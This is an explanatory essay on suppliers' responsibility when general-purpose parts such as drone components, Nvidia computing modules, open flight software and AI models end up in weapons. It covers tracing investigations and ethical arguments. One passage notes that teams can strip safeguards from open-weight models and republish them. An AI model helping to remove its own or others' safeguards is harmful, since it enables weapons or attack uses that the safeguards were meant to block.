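# Supplier Responsibility for Misuse of General-Purpose AI Components

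## How general-purpose parts end up in weapons

A general-purpose component is a part, program or AI model, such as an electric motor, a small computer board or a language model, that is made for many uses and that other people build into their own products. Most buyers use these components harmlessly, but some build weapons with them. A supplier is anyone who makes, sells or publishes a component. Supplier responsibility concerns what the supplier should have done before the misuse and what it must answer for afterwards.

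Officials call such goods dual-use because they have both civilian and military or harmful uses. Technology has long moved in both directions between civilian and military use. The Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign-policy institute, points out that the internet and satellite navigation began as secret US military projects. Most of the components that trouble suppliers today start as civilian products, sold in shops or downloaded online, and end up on the battlefield.

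### Four kinds of component

The most familiar example is the quadcopter, a small aircraft that uses four electric motors to fly and steer. Its parts are ordinary: a frame, motors, a battery, a camera, a radio, a navigation receiver and a flight controller, the circuit board that reads the motion sensors and sets the speed of each motor. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, reviews a similar list to see which parts Ukraine can make, and finds that Ukrainian assembly still depends on imports.

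The two sides in the Ukraine war together used tens of thousands of drones a month in 2022 and hundreds of thousands a month in 2024, according to *Drones* (Tollast, 2025), a study for the Royal United Services Institute in London. Most were quadcopters or similar multirotor craft, and some cost only a few hundred dollars. Civilian demand helps explain the low price. The batteries use the same kind of cells as electric cars, and Chinese factories, which supply about 80% of the world market for multirotor drones and their parts, already produce at enormous scale. Certain non-Chinese substitutes cost up to ten times as much. The parts are also used in larger weapons. Ukraine's defence ministry found that the flight controller of the Molniya, a Russian drone, runs on a processor common in small quadcopters.

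A computing module is a small board with a processor strong enough to run an AI model without a link to a data centre. Robot makers and factories buy such boards for jobs like spotting faulty goods on a conveyor. In a drone, the same board can pick out a target after jamming has cut the pilot's radio link. Nvidia's Jetson Orin series is the best-known example. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* describes a report by Ukrainian military intelligence that it found a Jetson Orin in the wreck of a Russian cruise missile.

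Flight software runs on a drone's flight controller. Two widely used examples, ArduPilot and PX4, are open-source, which means anyone may download, change and install the code. A drone follows a list of coordinates whether it is surveying a field or carrying a bomb, so the code needs little change to switch between the two. *Drone Electronics Supply Chains Revealed*, a guide from the circuit-design software maker Altium, explains that civilian and military drones already share motors, batteries, sensors and chips. Open flight software helps builders combine parts from different makers.

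AI models are the newest kind of general-purpose part. The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many products further along the supply chain. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out that other people can fine-tune such a model (train it further for their own purposes) without knowing how its makers built it, and that the makers need not know how or why they do so.

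Unlike a motor, a model does not have to be inside the weapon. It may recognise targets on board a drone, but it may also help someone develop a chemical weapon or attack a computer network. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines for developers, includes the last two scenarios. It cautions that the model is only one element in such harm, which often also requires physical equipment and a means of delivery.

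Suppliers deliver AI models in two main ways. With hosted access, the model stays on the supplier's computers and users send it requests, so the supplier can monitor use and stop it. With open weights, the supplier publishes the model's learned numerical parameters, and anyone can download, run and alter the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places both on a wider spectrum that includes intermediate options, such as letting customers fine-tune a model they cannot download.

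### From the maker to the user

A component seldom goes straight from its maker to a weapon. The maker sells to a distributor, the distributor sells to resellers, a weapon builder buys from one of them, and a military unit or armed group uses the weapon. The maker sees the distributor's orders. The distributor knows the reseller's name, the delivery address and the quantity. The reseller deals with the weapon builder and may well guess what the order is for, but has little reason to ask because it profits from the sale. The builder knows what the part will do but may not know where it came from. Tollast found that many chip datasheets do not name the country of manufacture. The soldier who uses the weapon knows the target but nothing about the seller.

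*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes this limited visibility in general terms. It models a supply chain as a graph in which each component is a point, with arrows leading to it from the components that went into it. Whoever holds a component typically knows its direct inputs, sometimes knows the inputs to those, and rarely knows the whole graph. If the holder can see *m* steps away, anything that passes between components farther away than that is hidden. The paper looks upstream, from a product to its sources, but a supplier worried about weapons has to look downstream, where *m* is often one, meaning that the maker can see its distributor but not the distributor's customers.

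A supplier's control over the first sale does not extend far down the supply chain. TechSpot reported that the Russian V2U attack drone contained an Nvidia module mounted on a Chinese-made carrier board (the base that gives the module its power and sockets). Nvidia routinely sells modules to buyers who mount them on such boards. Smugglers, meanwhile, relabel modules as consumer gadgets and post them in small parcels through shell companies in places such as Hong Kong, Singapore and Turkey. In response to the missile find, Nvidia said that pre-owned modules circulate through resellers and that it cannot track products after sale. It can still act against its distributors, and has said that it would cut off any that broke export rules, according to Tom's Hardware. European chipmakers are in a similar position. *European components still found in Russian weapons* (Zander, 2026) reports that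 Ukrainian officials say Western chips still reach Russia through third countries, while the European firms insist that they follow the rules. Both statements can be true, because a firm can comply fully at the first sale and lose track of the part when it is resold.

AI models have intermediaries too. The U.S. AI Safety Institute lists cloud companies, platforms that host models for download, firms that adapt models, application developers and app stores. With hosted access, every request reaches the computers on which the supplier runs the model, however many companies stand in between, so the supplier can read the request even if it cannot tell who wrote it or why. With open weights, the hosting platform may count downloads, but the developer cannot directly observe anything that happens after a download.

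Models are also harder to trace to their source than chips, because the chips on a circuit board from a wreck carry markings. Hopkins and colleagues compare a fine-tuned model to a blended soup, whose ingredients are hard to tell apart.

### Misuse, diversion and lawful military use

Diversion occurs when a component goes to a user or use other than the one declared at sale, which can in principle be checked against shipping papers. Misuse is harmful use that the supplier neither intended nor permitted, so identifying it also requires knowing the supplier's purposes and rules. Either can occur without the other. A reseller who declares a camera drone for a farm in Kazakhstan but sells it to a wedding photographer in Moscow has diverted it, perhaps illegally, but harmed no one. Someone who downloads open weights and retrains the model to write attack code has misused it, but has not diverted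 it because they declared nothing.

In lawful military use, armed forces buy components openly, under laws that allow the sale, and the supplier knows what they are for. A firm that sells motors to a defence ministry has helped to arm it, and no one has deceived the firm. The firm or its government may still come to judge the sale differently. Canada banned exports of optical sensors to Türkiye in 2021, after the Turkish TB-2 drone had appeared in the war over Nagorno-Karabakh. The Lowy Institute commented that the ban came too late.

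These distinctions are hard to draw in Ukraine because both armies use the same parts. *The Drone Supply Chain War* (Amoah, Bazilian and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly every uncrewed system on either side contains materials and components from China. A Ukrainian drone maker told the Financial Times that when his firm asks a Chinese manufacturer about a part, the manufacturer first denies making it, then offers on a second request to sell it to Ukraine too. He also said that when Ukraine orders something new, samples appear in Russia within a week (relayed in DroneXL's *China vs. Ukraine*, 2026).

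Whether one of these sales is wrongful depends on whose law applies. The United States has in effect banned exports of advanced chips to Russia since early 2022. China, by Tollast's account, has tightened its controls on Ukraine in particular while more components flow to Russia. Trading companies buy from Chinese makers and quietly resell, at a small markup, to customers the makers may not supply. StrategyPage's *Logistics* describes them doing this for Ukraine. Most European governments would welcome a trader who secretly supplied Chinese motors to a workshop in Kyiv but prosecute one who secretly supplied American modules to a factory in Russia, although both traders would be diverting goods in the same sense.

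A supplier can try to stay neutral in a war by refusing to supply either side. In October 2022, CUAV, a Chinese maker of drone electronics, announced that it barred sales of its products for military use in Ukraine and Russia. Under that rule, using a CUAV board in a Ukrainian scout drone is as much a misuse as using one in a Russian drone. The rule made clear what CUAV permitted, but it did not determine where its products went. DroneXL (2025) reported that Ukrainian military intelligence later found CUAV parts in a Russian reconnaissance drone.

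If misuse is defined as use the supplier does not permit, a supplier that permits everything can never face misuse. Export law and criminal law therefore have to supply a second standard that applies whatever the terms of sale allow. Conflict also arises when a supplier forbids what its own government considers lawful. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, does not allow their use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The US government wanted the military to have them for "any lawful use", according to an AFP story in The News. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026.

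Two courts have since disagreed about the government's response. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one and called it reasonable, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full appeals court would probably grant a rehearing. The litigation concerns what a government may do to a supplier that holds to its terms. It does not resolve the underlying disagreement, so using Claude in an autonomous weapon could still be misuse under Anthropic's rules and lawful military use under the Pentagon's.

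### What the supplier can still control

Whoever does the judging, a supplier can act only on what it knows and can reach. That depends mostly on whether it can identify the buyer, see how the component is used, withdraw it, and stop others from copying it.

| Component | Identify the buyer? | See the use? | Withdraw the component? | Stop copying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopters and their parts | First buyer yes; later buyers only if distributors and resellers pass on names | Rarely: a finished drone may connect to its maker's servers, but a bare part sends nothing back | Future sales and updates only | Partly: each copy takes a factory, but rivals can imitate simple parts quickly |
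| Computing modules | First buyer yes; resale and second-hand buyers mostly no | No, in ordinary use | Future sales and support only; modules already sold keep working | Largely: few factories can make the processor |
| Open-source flight software | No | No | No | No: the licence allows copying |
| AI model, hosted access | Account holder yes; people behind another company's application often no | Requests and answers yes; purpose only by inference | Yes: the supplier can close an account or switch off the model | Largely, while the weights stay secure |
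| AI model, open weights | No, once anyone may download | No, apart from indirect signs | No | No |

Open weights share every answer with flight software but almost none with the hosted version of the same model, so the row that applies depends on how the supplier delivers the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, points out that a developer can publish a hosted model later but cannot reverse the release. Hosting platforms can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but anyone with a stored copy can keep using and sharing it.

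Publishing a model also makes it available to every kind of user at once. The largest open models require expensive computers and expertise to run and retrain, which keeps some people from using them. But Tse and colleagues warn that a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered version, which ordinary users can then run without doing the difficult work themselves.

The answers for hosted access hold only while the model runs on computers that the supplier controls. Anthropic told the appeals court that once the Pentagon deploys its models, it cannot see how they are used and has no "kill switch", as Axios reported in *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026). But the government had argued in March that the company could disable or alter its model in the middle of a military operation. If Anthropic is right, a model in a classified system resembles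 a computing module after sale, in that the supplier knows exactly who has it but cannot monitor its use or take it back. The appeals court still gave weight to the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". That could happen without any action by Anthropic, because a model trained to refuse certain tasks would still refuse them on the customer's machines.

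## Tracing a part from a weapon back to its seller

Most physical components send no data back to their makers, so a supplier usually learns of misuse only when someone finds its part in a weapon. Investigators can then try to establish how the part got there. Its markings identify the maker but not the trader who last sold it, and investigators can seldom question the people who built the weapon. They therefore start with the maker and follow the sales forward, one company at a time, towards the place where the part turned up.

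Conflict Armament Research, a London-based organisation, sends investigators into war zones to examine captured weapons. Its detailed 2020 study, *Procurement Networks Behind Islamic State Improvised Weapon Programmes*, traces the supply of chemicals, electronics and drones to Islamic State, which held large parts of Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2017.

### How investigators carry out a trace

1. Investigators examine the item in person, usually in the custody of the army or police unit that captured it. They photograph it, record the date and position, and ask the unit how it came by the item.
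2. They read the markings, inside and out. A serial number belongs to a single item, while a lot or batch number covers everything made in one production run.
3. They send the maker a trace request, which gives the markings and asks whether the item is genuine, when it left the factory and who bought it.
4. They put similar questions to that buyer, then to the buyer's own customer, and carry on until a company has no record or gives no answer.
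5. They fill gaps with other evidence, such as customs papers, bank transfers, court files and interviews with traders.
6. They contact the companies and governments that feature in their findings.

Conflict Armament Research does not base its investigations on pictures from social media, because their origin is hard to verify and they often do not show the markings needed for a trace. It also traces only some of the items it documents, because requesting a trace for every item would overburden the manufacturers and governments that have to search their files. Some items cannot be traced at all, such as most loose small-calibre ammunition, which carries no lot number.

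Good records can let investigators trace a product through more than one sale, as happened with sorbitol, a food additive that Islamic State diverted to its weapon workshops. Between November 2016 and May 2017, field teams documented more than 100 sacks of it at captured sites in northern Iraq. Within three weeks of a trace request, the French manufacturer supplied invoices and shipping papers for its sale to a Turkish food distributor. The distributor matched the lot numbers to two shipments it had delivered to a crossing on the Syrian border in September and December 2015, for two sister companies in Aleppo. Conflict Armament Research could not reach either company, so the records end at the border, about a year before field teams found the first sacks in Iraq.

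The organisation used this method to identify more than 50 companies in over 20 countries that had made or distributed goods which Islamic State then used in bombs, drones and other weapons. Some of these goods had left factories in Europe and Asia as little as six months before security forces recovered them, so the group was buying new supplies from abroad as well as looting captured towns. From 2019 the investigators concentrated on the part of the route they understood least, between the regional distributors and the workshops. The count of companies is best read as a minimum, because it rests on what the investigators' teams were able to examine. They describe their account as neither exhaustive nor necessarily representative.

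### Seven quadcopters captured in Iraq

Islamic State obtained its chemicals through a few bulk buyers, many of them near Turkey's border with Syria, but its quadcopters came by more scattered routes. Conflict Armament Research documented 28 Chinese-made quadcopters that Iraqi forces had recovered between December 2016 and September 2019, and traced seven to independent distributors in five countries. Two went through Kuwait, two through Singapore, and one each through Lebanon, Turkey and Uzbekistan.

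Five of the seven traces end with the distributor. The other two go one sale further, and neither reaches the person who passed the aircraft to Islamic State.

In the Lebanese case, the distributor matched the drone's serial number to a cash sale in November 2015. It said it had sold the aircraft for $1,350 to an information-technology company in Baghdad, along with three others of the same model. According to its records, the same customer bought 21 drones in five consignments between August 2015 and March 2016. The Baghdad company denies buying any drones. Because the sale was in cash, investigators had no bank transfer to check the two accounts against.

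The other trace leads from Singapore to Dubai. In August 2016, the Singapore distributor sold 150 drones, including this one, to a Dubai trading company that owned a small electronics shop in the Deira district. The owner told investigators that the shop sold each quadcopter individually to walk-in customers who paid cash. He said he kept no record of names or serial numbers, and that no rule in Dubai required him to. The United Arab Emirates introduced registration for individual drones in May 2017, too late to help trace this one.

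The Singapore distributor also said that it had sold the Dubai company around 100 quadcopters a month at the peak of demand, in late 2015 and 2016. Conflict Armament Research could confirm only the August 2016 shipment. Import statistics for the Emirates show a sharp rise in 2016 under the customs code used for these shipments, but that code also covers other toys. Customs data are also a poor guide here because the Chinese manufacturer had described quadcopters sent from Hong Kong to the Dubai company as "digital cameras" on shipping papers.

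The investigators suggest that price may partly explain why the purchases were so dispersed. Each aircraft cost between $1,000 and $1,500, so buying them one at a time in a shop avoided the large, traceable bank transfer that a bulk order would have required. It also meant that suppliers higher up the chain saw nothing odd, because 150 camera drones are an ordinary order for a retailer in a large trading city. The manufacturer knew the name of the Dubai company because it had shipped goods there directly, but the records stopped one sale before the customers who mattered.

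### Where the records run out

A trace fails when one company in the chain did not record which item went to which customer, even if all the others did. Between 2015 and 2017, field teams found more than 100 drums of Chinese-made aluminium paste, an ingredient of industrial paint, at six Islamic State explosives sites in Iraq. The drums had lot numbers, came from one factory within an eight-month period, and all carried the same Istanbul distributor's label. But the distributor did not record its sales by lot before 2018, so it could not match any drum to a customer.

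The distributor could search its list of customers since 2013 for unusual orders, and it found one for about six tonnes of the paste from a mobile phone trader near the Syrian border. The order makes the trader a likely source of the drums but does not prove it. A man who helped run the business told Conflict Armament Research that it had never sold to Islamic State and that he did not remember the paste. The distributor has since begun to record sales by batch.

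A buyer's name can also point to the wrong person. In November 2019 the US Treasury sanctioned two men with the same names as the phone trader's owner and his brother. Conflict Armament Research compared birth dates, identity numbers and census records, and concluded that the Treasury had probably listed a cousin and an uncle who had no part in the business. One of them had already changed his surname to avoid the confusion.

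When lot records are missing, investigators sometimes look for patterns in overall sales. In April 2015, journalists photographed sacks of fertiliser crossing from Turkey into territory held by Islamic State, and field teams later documented sacks of the same brand in Iraq. The manufacturer's surviving records did not identify sales by lot, so the investigators went through more than 2,800 of its transactions. They found that sales in the Turkish border province had surged in April 2015, almost entirely because of one buyer. This narrowed the search considerably, but the sacks could still have come from that buyer, a second local company or someone outside the province. Both local companies deny any link to Islamic State.

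Old electronic parts are also hard to trace. Conflict Armament Research's *Evolution of UAVs employed by Houthi forces in Yemen* describes a drone that United Arab Emirates forces reportedly captured in Yemen in April 2018. The drone contained a voltage regulator, a chip that keeps the electrical supply steady. Its maker, STMicroelectronics, confirmed that the chip was genuine and had been shipped in October or November 2009, but had no record of the recipient. In the more than eight years between shipment and capture, the chip could have changed hands many times or sat in a warehouse.

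Someone can also destroy the marking on purpose. A second drone captured in Yemen that year had a German engine with its serial number ground off. The manufacturer said it did not have enough information to confirm where the engine had gone. A United Nations panel of experts later recovered the number and traced the engine to a shipment of 21 that the manufacturer had exported to a company in Athens in June 2015. The panel found that the engines had gone on to a firm in Iran, in violation of German law. A serial number that survives grinding, or that also appears inside the product, can allow investigators to match a part to its sales record even after someone has tried to remove the marking.

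Delays also hinder tracing. One fertiliser company replied to a trace request from Conflict Armament Research in four days, but the Lebanese drone distributor took two and a half years. Companies throw files away in the meantime, and the Istanbul distributor no longer had its full sales records for the period when it sold the paste.

Software is much harder to trace. An investigator who recovers flight software from a wreck may be able to identify the program, but everyone who downloads it receives the same file, so there is no serial number or first buyer to trace. The same is true of open weights. Suppliers of hosted models have account records, but a model used to help design a weapon leaves no marked part in the wreckage, so investigators may never know to ask for those records.

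### Nvidia modules in Russian weapons

Ukraine examines Russian weapons on a much larger scale, and its military intelligence service, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, publishes the findings in a database called War & Sanctions. Jackson (2026), an American lawyer, reports in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* that the database held 6,377 records of components and 214 entries for weapons by 13 November 2026. Nine of the component records were for Nvidia parts, found in several reconnaissance and attack drones and one cruise missile. Each record describes a component found in a type of weapon, so the number of records doesn't show how many Nvidia modules Russia has used.

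Nvidia is one of many foreign firms whose products turn up in Russian drones. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* reports that the Lancet-3, a Russian attack drone, combines an Nvidia Jetson module with a satellite-navigation unit from the Swiss company U-Blox. Investigators have also found U-Blox units in two other drones that Russia flies, the Orlan-10 and the Shahed-136. Chinese parts are often found alongside the Western ones. For example, Ukraine's database includes a Chinese camera from the jet-powered Geran-4.

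Two Russian attack drones, the V2U and the MS001, drew attention to the newer Jetson Orin in 2025. Ukrainian intelligence reported that the V2U used the module as its central processor, and iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* gave the module's price as $249. The MS001 is an upgraded Russian version of the Iranian-designed Shahed. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* reported that Ukrainian intelligence analysed it in June 2025 and found the same flight controller, power supply and navigation system as in the standard model, plus a new signal-processing unit built around a Jetson.

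The official record appeared three days after that analysis. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025) identifies the part as a Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit, a version Nvidia sells to people learning to build such systems. The entry lists the maker and the country of its headquarters, and includes a photograph. The service had finished the second step of the procedure above. For the rest, it used the entry to ask readers for anything they knew about the part's origin, date of manufacture and route to Russia.

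A module found in a wreck is firm evidence of the drone's hardware but weaker evidence of its capabilities. A Ukrainian major general, Vladyslav Klochkov, called the MS001 "a digital predator" that finds and ranks its own targets, according to TechSpot's *Russia field-testing new AI drone powered by Nvidia's Jetson Orin supercomputer*. The intelligence service's analysts wrote more cautiously of potential AI capabilities. A Jetson can run target-recognition software or process video for a human operator, and only the program stored on it would show which it was doing.

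The find that provoked the most questions came a year later, on 12 August 2026, when the service announced that it had identified a Jetson Orin in the S-71 Monochrome, a new Russian cruise missile. *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (Levytska, 2026) reports that the service was again careful about the purpose, saying that the part "may indicate" the use of AI in the missile. The markings matched the Jetson Orin NX with 16 gigabytes of memory, and HotHardware reported that they dated its processor's packaging to October 2025. Jackson adds another weapon from the same month, the Molniya drone, which The New York Times investigated.

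Accounts of the August announcement differ on where some of the other parts came from. ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* places 35 identified components in the missile, while Levytska writes that they came from samples of Russian weaponry in general. Her account is likelier because the list includes pieces of the homing head of the Kinzhal, a different missile. Accounts also differ on the Chinese camera, which HotHardware places in the S-71 and ArmyInform in the Geran-4. These discrepancies don't cast doubt on the finding about the Jetson. But a supplier that receives such a report should ask for the original record and photographs before it searches its sales files, because an error about the weapon could lead it to the wrong customer.

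### Nvidia's replies and the routes into Russia

After both sets of finds, Nvidia said that Jetson modules were not available in Russia and not designed for military purposes. In 2026 it also described them as "consumer-grade products sold to students, developers, and startups" and said the second-hand trade was difficult to track. Its warning was less specific than in 2025, when it had promised to cut off distributors that broke the export rules. Nvidia now said it would take "appropriate action" against any customer that broke them.

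OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* points out that Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in 2022, a year before the Jetson model found in the missile came out. The module therefore cannot be left over from Nvidia's own Russian sales and must have arrived through someone else.

The suggestion that the processor was second-hand fits the dates less well. Ukraine announced the find about ten months after the processor was packaged. In that time, it had to be built into a module, sold, taken to Russia and installed in a missile that Russia then fired. A first owner could have used the module and resold it within those months, but a new module bought from a reseller would fit the dates at least as easily.

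Nvidia's remark about tracking is true of most computing modules, but a company that cannot track a module may still be able to trace it. Tracking means following a product after the sale, which would require the module to report its position or every later owner to register. Tracing needs only a record, made at the first sale, of which serial numbers went to which distributor. In its 2026 statement, Nvidia did not say whether it had looked up the module from the missile, or who first bought it.

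Customs records give a broader view of the trade. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* relays a December 2026 report by the Finnish broadcaster Yle that Russian companies, most of them on US or EU sanctions lists, had bought more than €100 million worth of Nvidia products since the full-scale invasion began in 2022. More than 300 companies, most of which appear in the data only once, made the deliveries from countries including the United Arab Emirates, Thailand, Serbia and China. The chief executive of a Finnish company that supplied Nvidia chips to a sanctioned firm in St Petersburg is now charged with violating sanctions.

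These figures cover all Nvidia products and do not connect any shipment to a particular weapon. They still show how little a supplier can achieve by blacklisting sellers after the event, because a trader that makes one delivery and never appears again loses nothing when the supplier or a government bans it. The US or EU later sanctioned almost 80 of the companies, according to a Russian-language account of the investigation, Pressorg24's *российские компании приобрели компоненты Nvidia на сумму свыше €100 млн*. Yle requested an interview with Nvidia about how it checks who finally receives its products, but the company did not respond.

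Ukraine directs its demands mainly at governments. ArmyInform reported that after the missile find, the intelligence service called for tighter sanctions and better coordination between countries. The service publishes its component data so that Ukraine's partners can see which foreign technologies matter most to Russian weapons and block the supply. Such a list helps customs officers decide which parcels to open. It would need to include each item's serial number as well as its model to help a manufacturer find the distributor responsible.

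### What a trace can prove about a supplier

A successful trace establishes whether the part is genuine, when it was made and who first bought it. If the part is counterfeit, the company whose name is on it never supplied it. The date shows whether the sale came before or after a ban or a war. STMicroelectronics shipped its voltage regulator in 2009, more than five years before the current war in Yemen began, and could hardly have foreseen its use in a Houthi drone. Once investigators know the first buyer, they know whom to question next, and suspicion can move away from the maker, as it did when the German engines turned out to have reached Iran through Athens.

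A complete chain of invoices leading back to a factory does not establish whether the maker was careless, was deceived or took every reasonable precaution. Conflict Armament Research states repeatedly that naming a company implies no wrongdoing. The manufacturer of the quadcopters, for example, sold a lawful product to ordinary distributors, and nothing in the sales records suggests that it knew where seven of them would end up. The organisation also found that the warning signs in an order are often visible only to the distributor.

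However, finding a part in a weapon changes what its supplier knows from then on. By the summer of 2025, Nvidia had publicly answered questions about Jetson modules in Russian drones. The processor in the missile was packaged that October, and by then the company knew that modules of this kind were reaching Russian weapon builders. Whether it could have stopped this one from reaching them depends on facts that circuit board markings don't show: which distributor sold the module, what that distributor had told Nvidia about its customers, and what Nvidia had changed since the first reports.

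## Judging what the supplier owes

Sales records could show what Nvidia knew about its distributors and what it did after the first reports. To decide whether that was enough, one also needs a standard for what a supplier ought to do. The moral argument for a duty has four premises:

1. The component contributed to the harm.
2. The supplier foresaw harm of this kind, or should have foreseen it.
3. The supplier could have lowered the risk at a reasonable cost.
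4. Another person's choice to do wrong does not cancel the supplier's duty.

If all four premises hold, the supplier ought to have taken the precautions described in premise 3. This does not make the supplier guilty of the attack, and a supplier that took reasonable precautions has done its duty even if someone still built the weapon.

### Contribution and foresight

An attack drone uses the same motor as a wedding photographer's camera drone, and bolts are used in nearly everything. If a supplier contributes to a weapon whenever it sells the builder something he needs, then the café that sold him lunch also contributed, and premise 1 is true of almost everyone.

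The best reply is that contribution comes in degrees. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin grade an accomplice's blame by several factors, including how bad the main wrong was, how much the accomplice contributed to it, and how much the accomplice knew. By these factors, the café's share of the blame is close to zero, because the builder has to eat no matter what he is making. A processor that lets a drone find its target after jamming has a specific function in the weapon, which would be worse without it.

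Even so, a supplier is less directly involved in the harm than the soldier who launches the drone. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland's *Responding to Global Poverty* (2016) treats enabling harm as separate from both doing harm and merely allowing it. Selling a component fits that category fairly well, because the seller injures no one but supplies something that the attacker then uses. It seems reasonable to ask more of the seller than of a bystander and less than of the soldier. The ordinariness of a part therefore doesn't refute premise 1, but it reduces how much the supplier must give up and makes the next two premises harder to establish.

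A supplier can dispute premise 2 by saying it had no idea its product would be misused. Sometimes this is true and a complete excuse, as it probably is for the voltage regulator that STMicroelectronics shipped in 2009. But a supplier could often have found out with a phone call, and excusing it anyway would reward companies for never asking. A supplier "should have foreseen" whatever a careful company in the same trade would have worked out from the information it had or could easily get. The Istanbul distributor of aluminium paste already had such information, because its own files included an order for about six tonnes from a mobile phone trader.

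The more specific a supplier's knowledge of misuse, the more the supplier has to do. Every maker of drone motors now knows that armies fly quadcopters, which is a reason to take cheap precautions, such as recording which distributor received which batch. Once investigators report finding a maker's own product in weapons, the maker has reason to question the distributors that handle that product. If the maker learns that a customer resells to a weapon factory, it has to stop supplying that customer.

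AI developers can also argue that their products are unpredictable. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft-funded paper from Queen Mary University of London, notes that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how others will use the models. It also cites the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's argument that many AI errors may be impossible to foresee. Unpredictability is a better defence to liability for accidents than for misuse. A developer can foresee that someone will ask its model for help breaking into a bank, even if it might not foresee that the model will misread a bank's instructions.

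### Cost and free choice

Most people who buy a general-purpose component are doing nothing wrong, so restricting it mostly burdens them. If the quadcopter manufacturer had stopped selling to the whole Middle East in 2015, drones would have been harder to get for Islamic State, but also for every surveyor and film crew in the region.

This is a strong objection to bans. But Premise 3 requires only that some useful precaution was available without undue burden, and some precautions burden lawful users far less than others. Lawful users would hardly notice if a maker recorded serial numbers, and a company that orders 150 computing modules can explain in an email what they are for. The loss to lawful users usually limits which precautions a supplier must take, and only occasionally rules out all of them.

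The supplier's own expenses also count, and a small workshop can afford less than a chip company. But a supplier that knows an order will be diverted cannot count the lost profit as a reason to fill it, just as a dealer in stolen goods cannot justify continuing by the income he would lose.

The objection to premise 4 goes too far in claiming that the free choices of the weapon builder and the soldier break the moral connection between the harm and anyone who acted earlier. Someone who lends a rifle to a neighbour who has just threatened to shoot his brother does wrong, even though the neighbour is free not to shoot. Blaming the lender doesn't make the neighbour any less guilty, because there is no fixed amount of blame to divide between them. The objection still has some merit, because nobody could trade if every seller had to answer for whatever its customers later did.

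Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people who intentionally take part in a collective wrong are accountable for it even if their own part made no difference. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew affected the outcome much. His principle applies to a trader who relabels modules so that a missile factory can get them, because the trader has joined the factory's project, but not to the modules' maker, which has no part in that project and may well want the factory to fail.

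Lepora and Goodin argue that a person can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, if he contributed to a wrong that he knew or should have known about. This is the version that applies to ordinary suppliers, and it makes premise 4 depend heavily on premise 2. The less a supplier could have known about the buyer's plans, the more reasonable it is to leave all responsibility with the buyer. Courts apply their own rules on causation and negligence in such cases.

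The argument also assumes that the final use was wrong. A firm that knowingly sells motors to an army has to ask whether the army's use of them is justified, and it can't answer that by checking the buyer's identity, however carefully.

### "Someone else would have sold it"

A supplier may accept all four premises and still say that refusing would have been pointless because the buyer would have gone to a competitor. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, later translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His examples were a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons and Britain's arms sales to South Africa. He wrote that if the excuse works in these cases, it works for nearly any wrong, since someone can always be found to take a job as a hired killer. But he thought the argument was hard to answer for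 people who, like him, judge actions by their consequences.

Glover separates this excuse from the claim that one's own contribution is too small to matter. He answers that claim with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village of a hundred people. In the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. In the second, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so every bandit can say that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go as hungry as in the first raid. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each person who adds to it is responsible for a fraction of it, which he calls the principle of divisibility. Damage from drones is a matter of degree, because more drones do more damage. A distributor that supplied one in a hundred of the modules used in a bombing campaign therefore cannot treat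 its share of the responsibility as zero.

Divisibility does not answer a seller who says that a rival would have supplied the same module, because the number of modules stays the same either way. For this case Glover turns to side effects. Someone who refuses the chemical weapons job can do something more useful instead, may influence colleagues, and can campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Small effects can also reinforce themselves, in what Glover calls spirals. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls and more people sell. Refusals might build up in the same way if each made a trade less respectable. But Glover admits that nobody can reliably predict where a spiral will start, and that in some cases the side effects favour taking the job.

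The excuse that refused buyers will go elsewhere is also seldom completely true. Suppose that 90% of the buyers a supplier refuses find another seller. If the supplier refuses 100 orders from weapon builders, it stops only 10, but that may still matter a great deal if each order would have become a missile.

The figures change if other sellers also refuse. Suppose the second seller refuses and again 10% of the buyers give up. Of the 90 remaining orders, 9 stop there and 81 move on. After *n* refusals in a row, 100 × 0.9ⁿ orders are left, which is about 39 after nine refusals. If there are only ten sellers and the tenth also refuses, all 39 stop, compared with the 10 stopped by the first refusal. A seller's claim that someone else would fill the order is therefore true only while another seller is willing to fill it.

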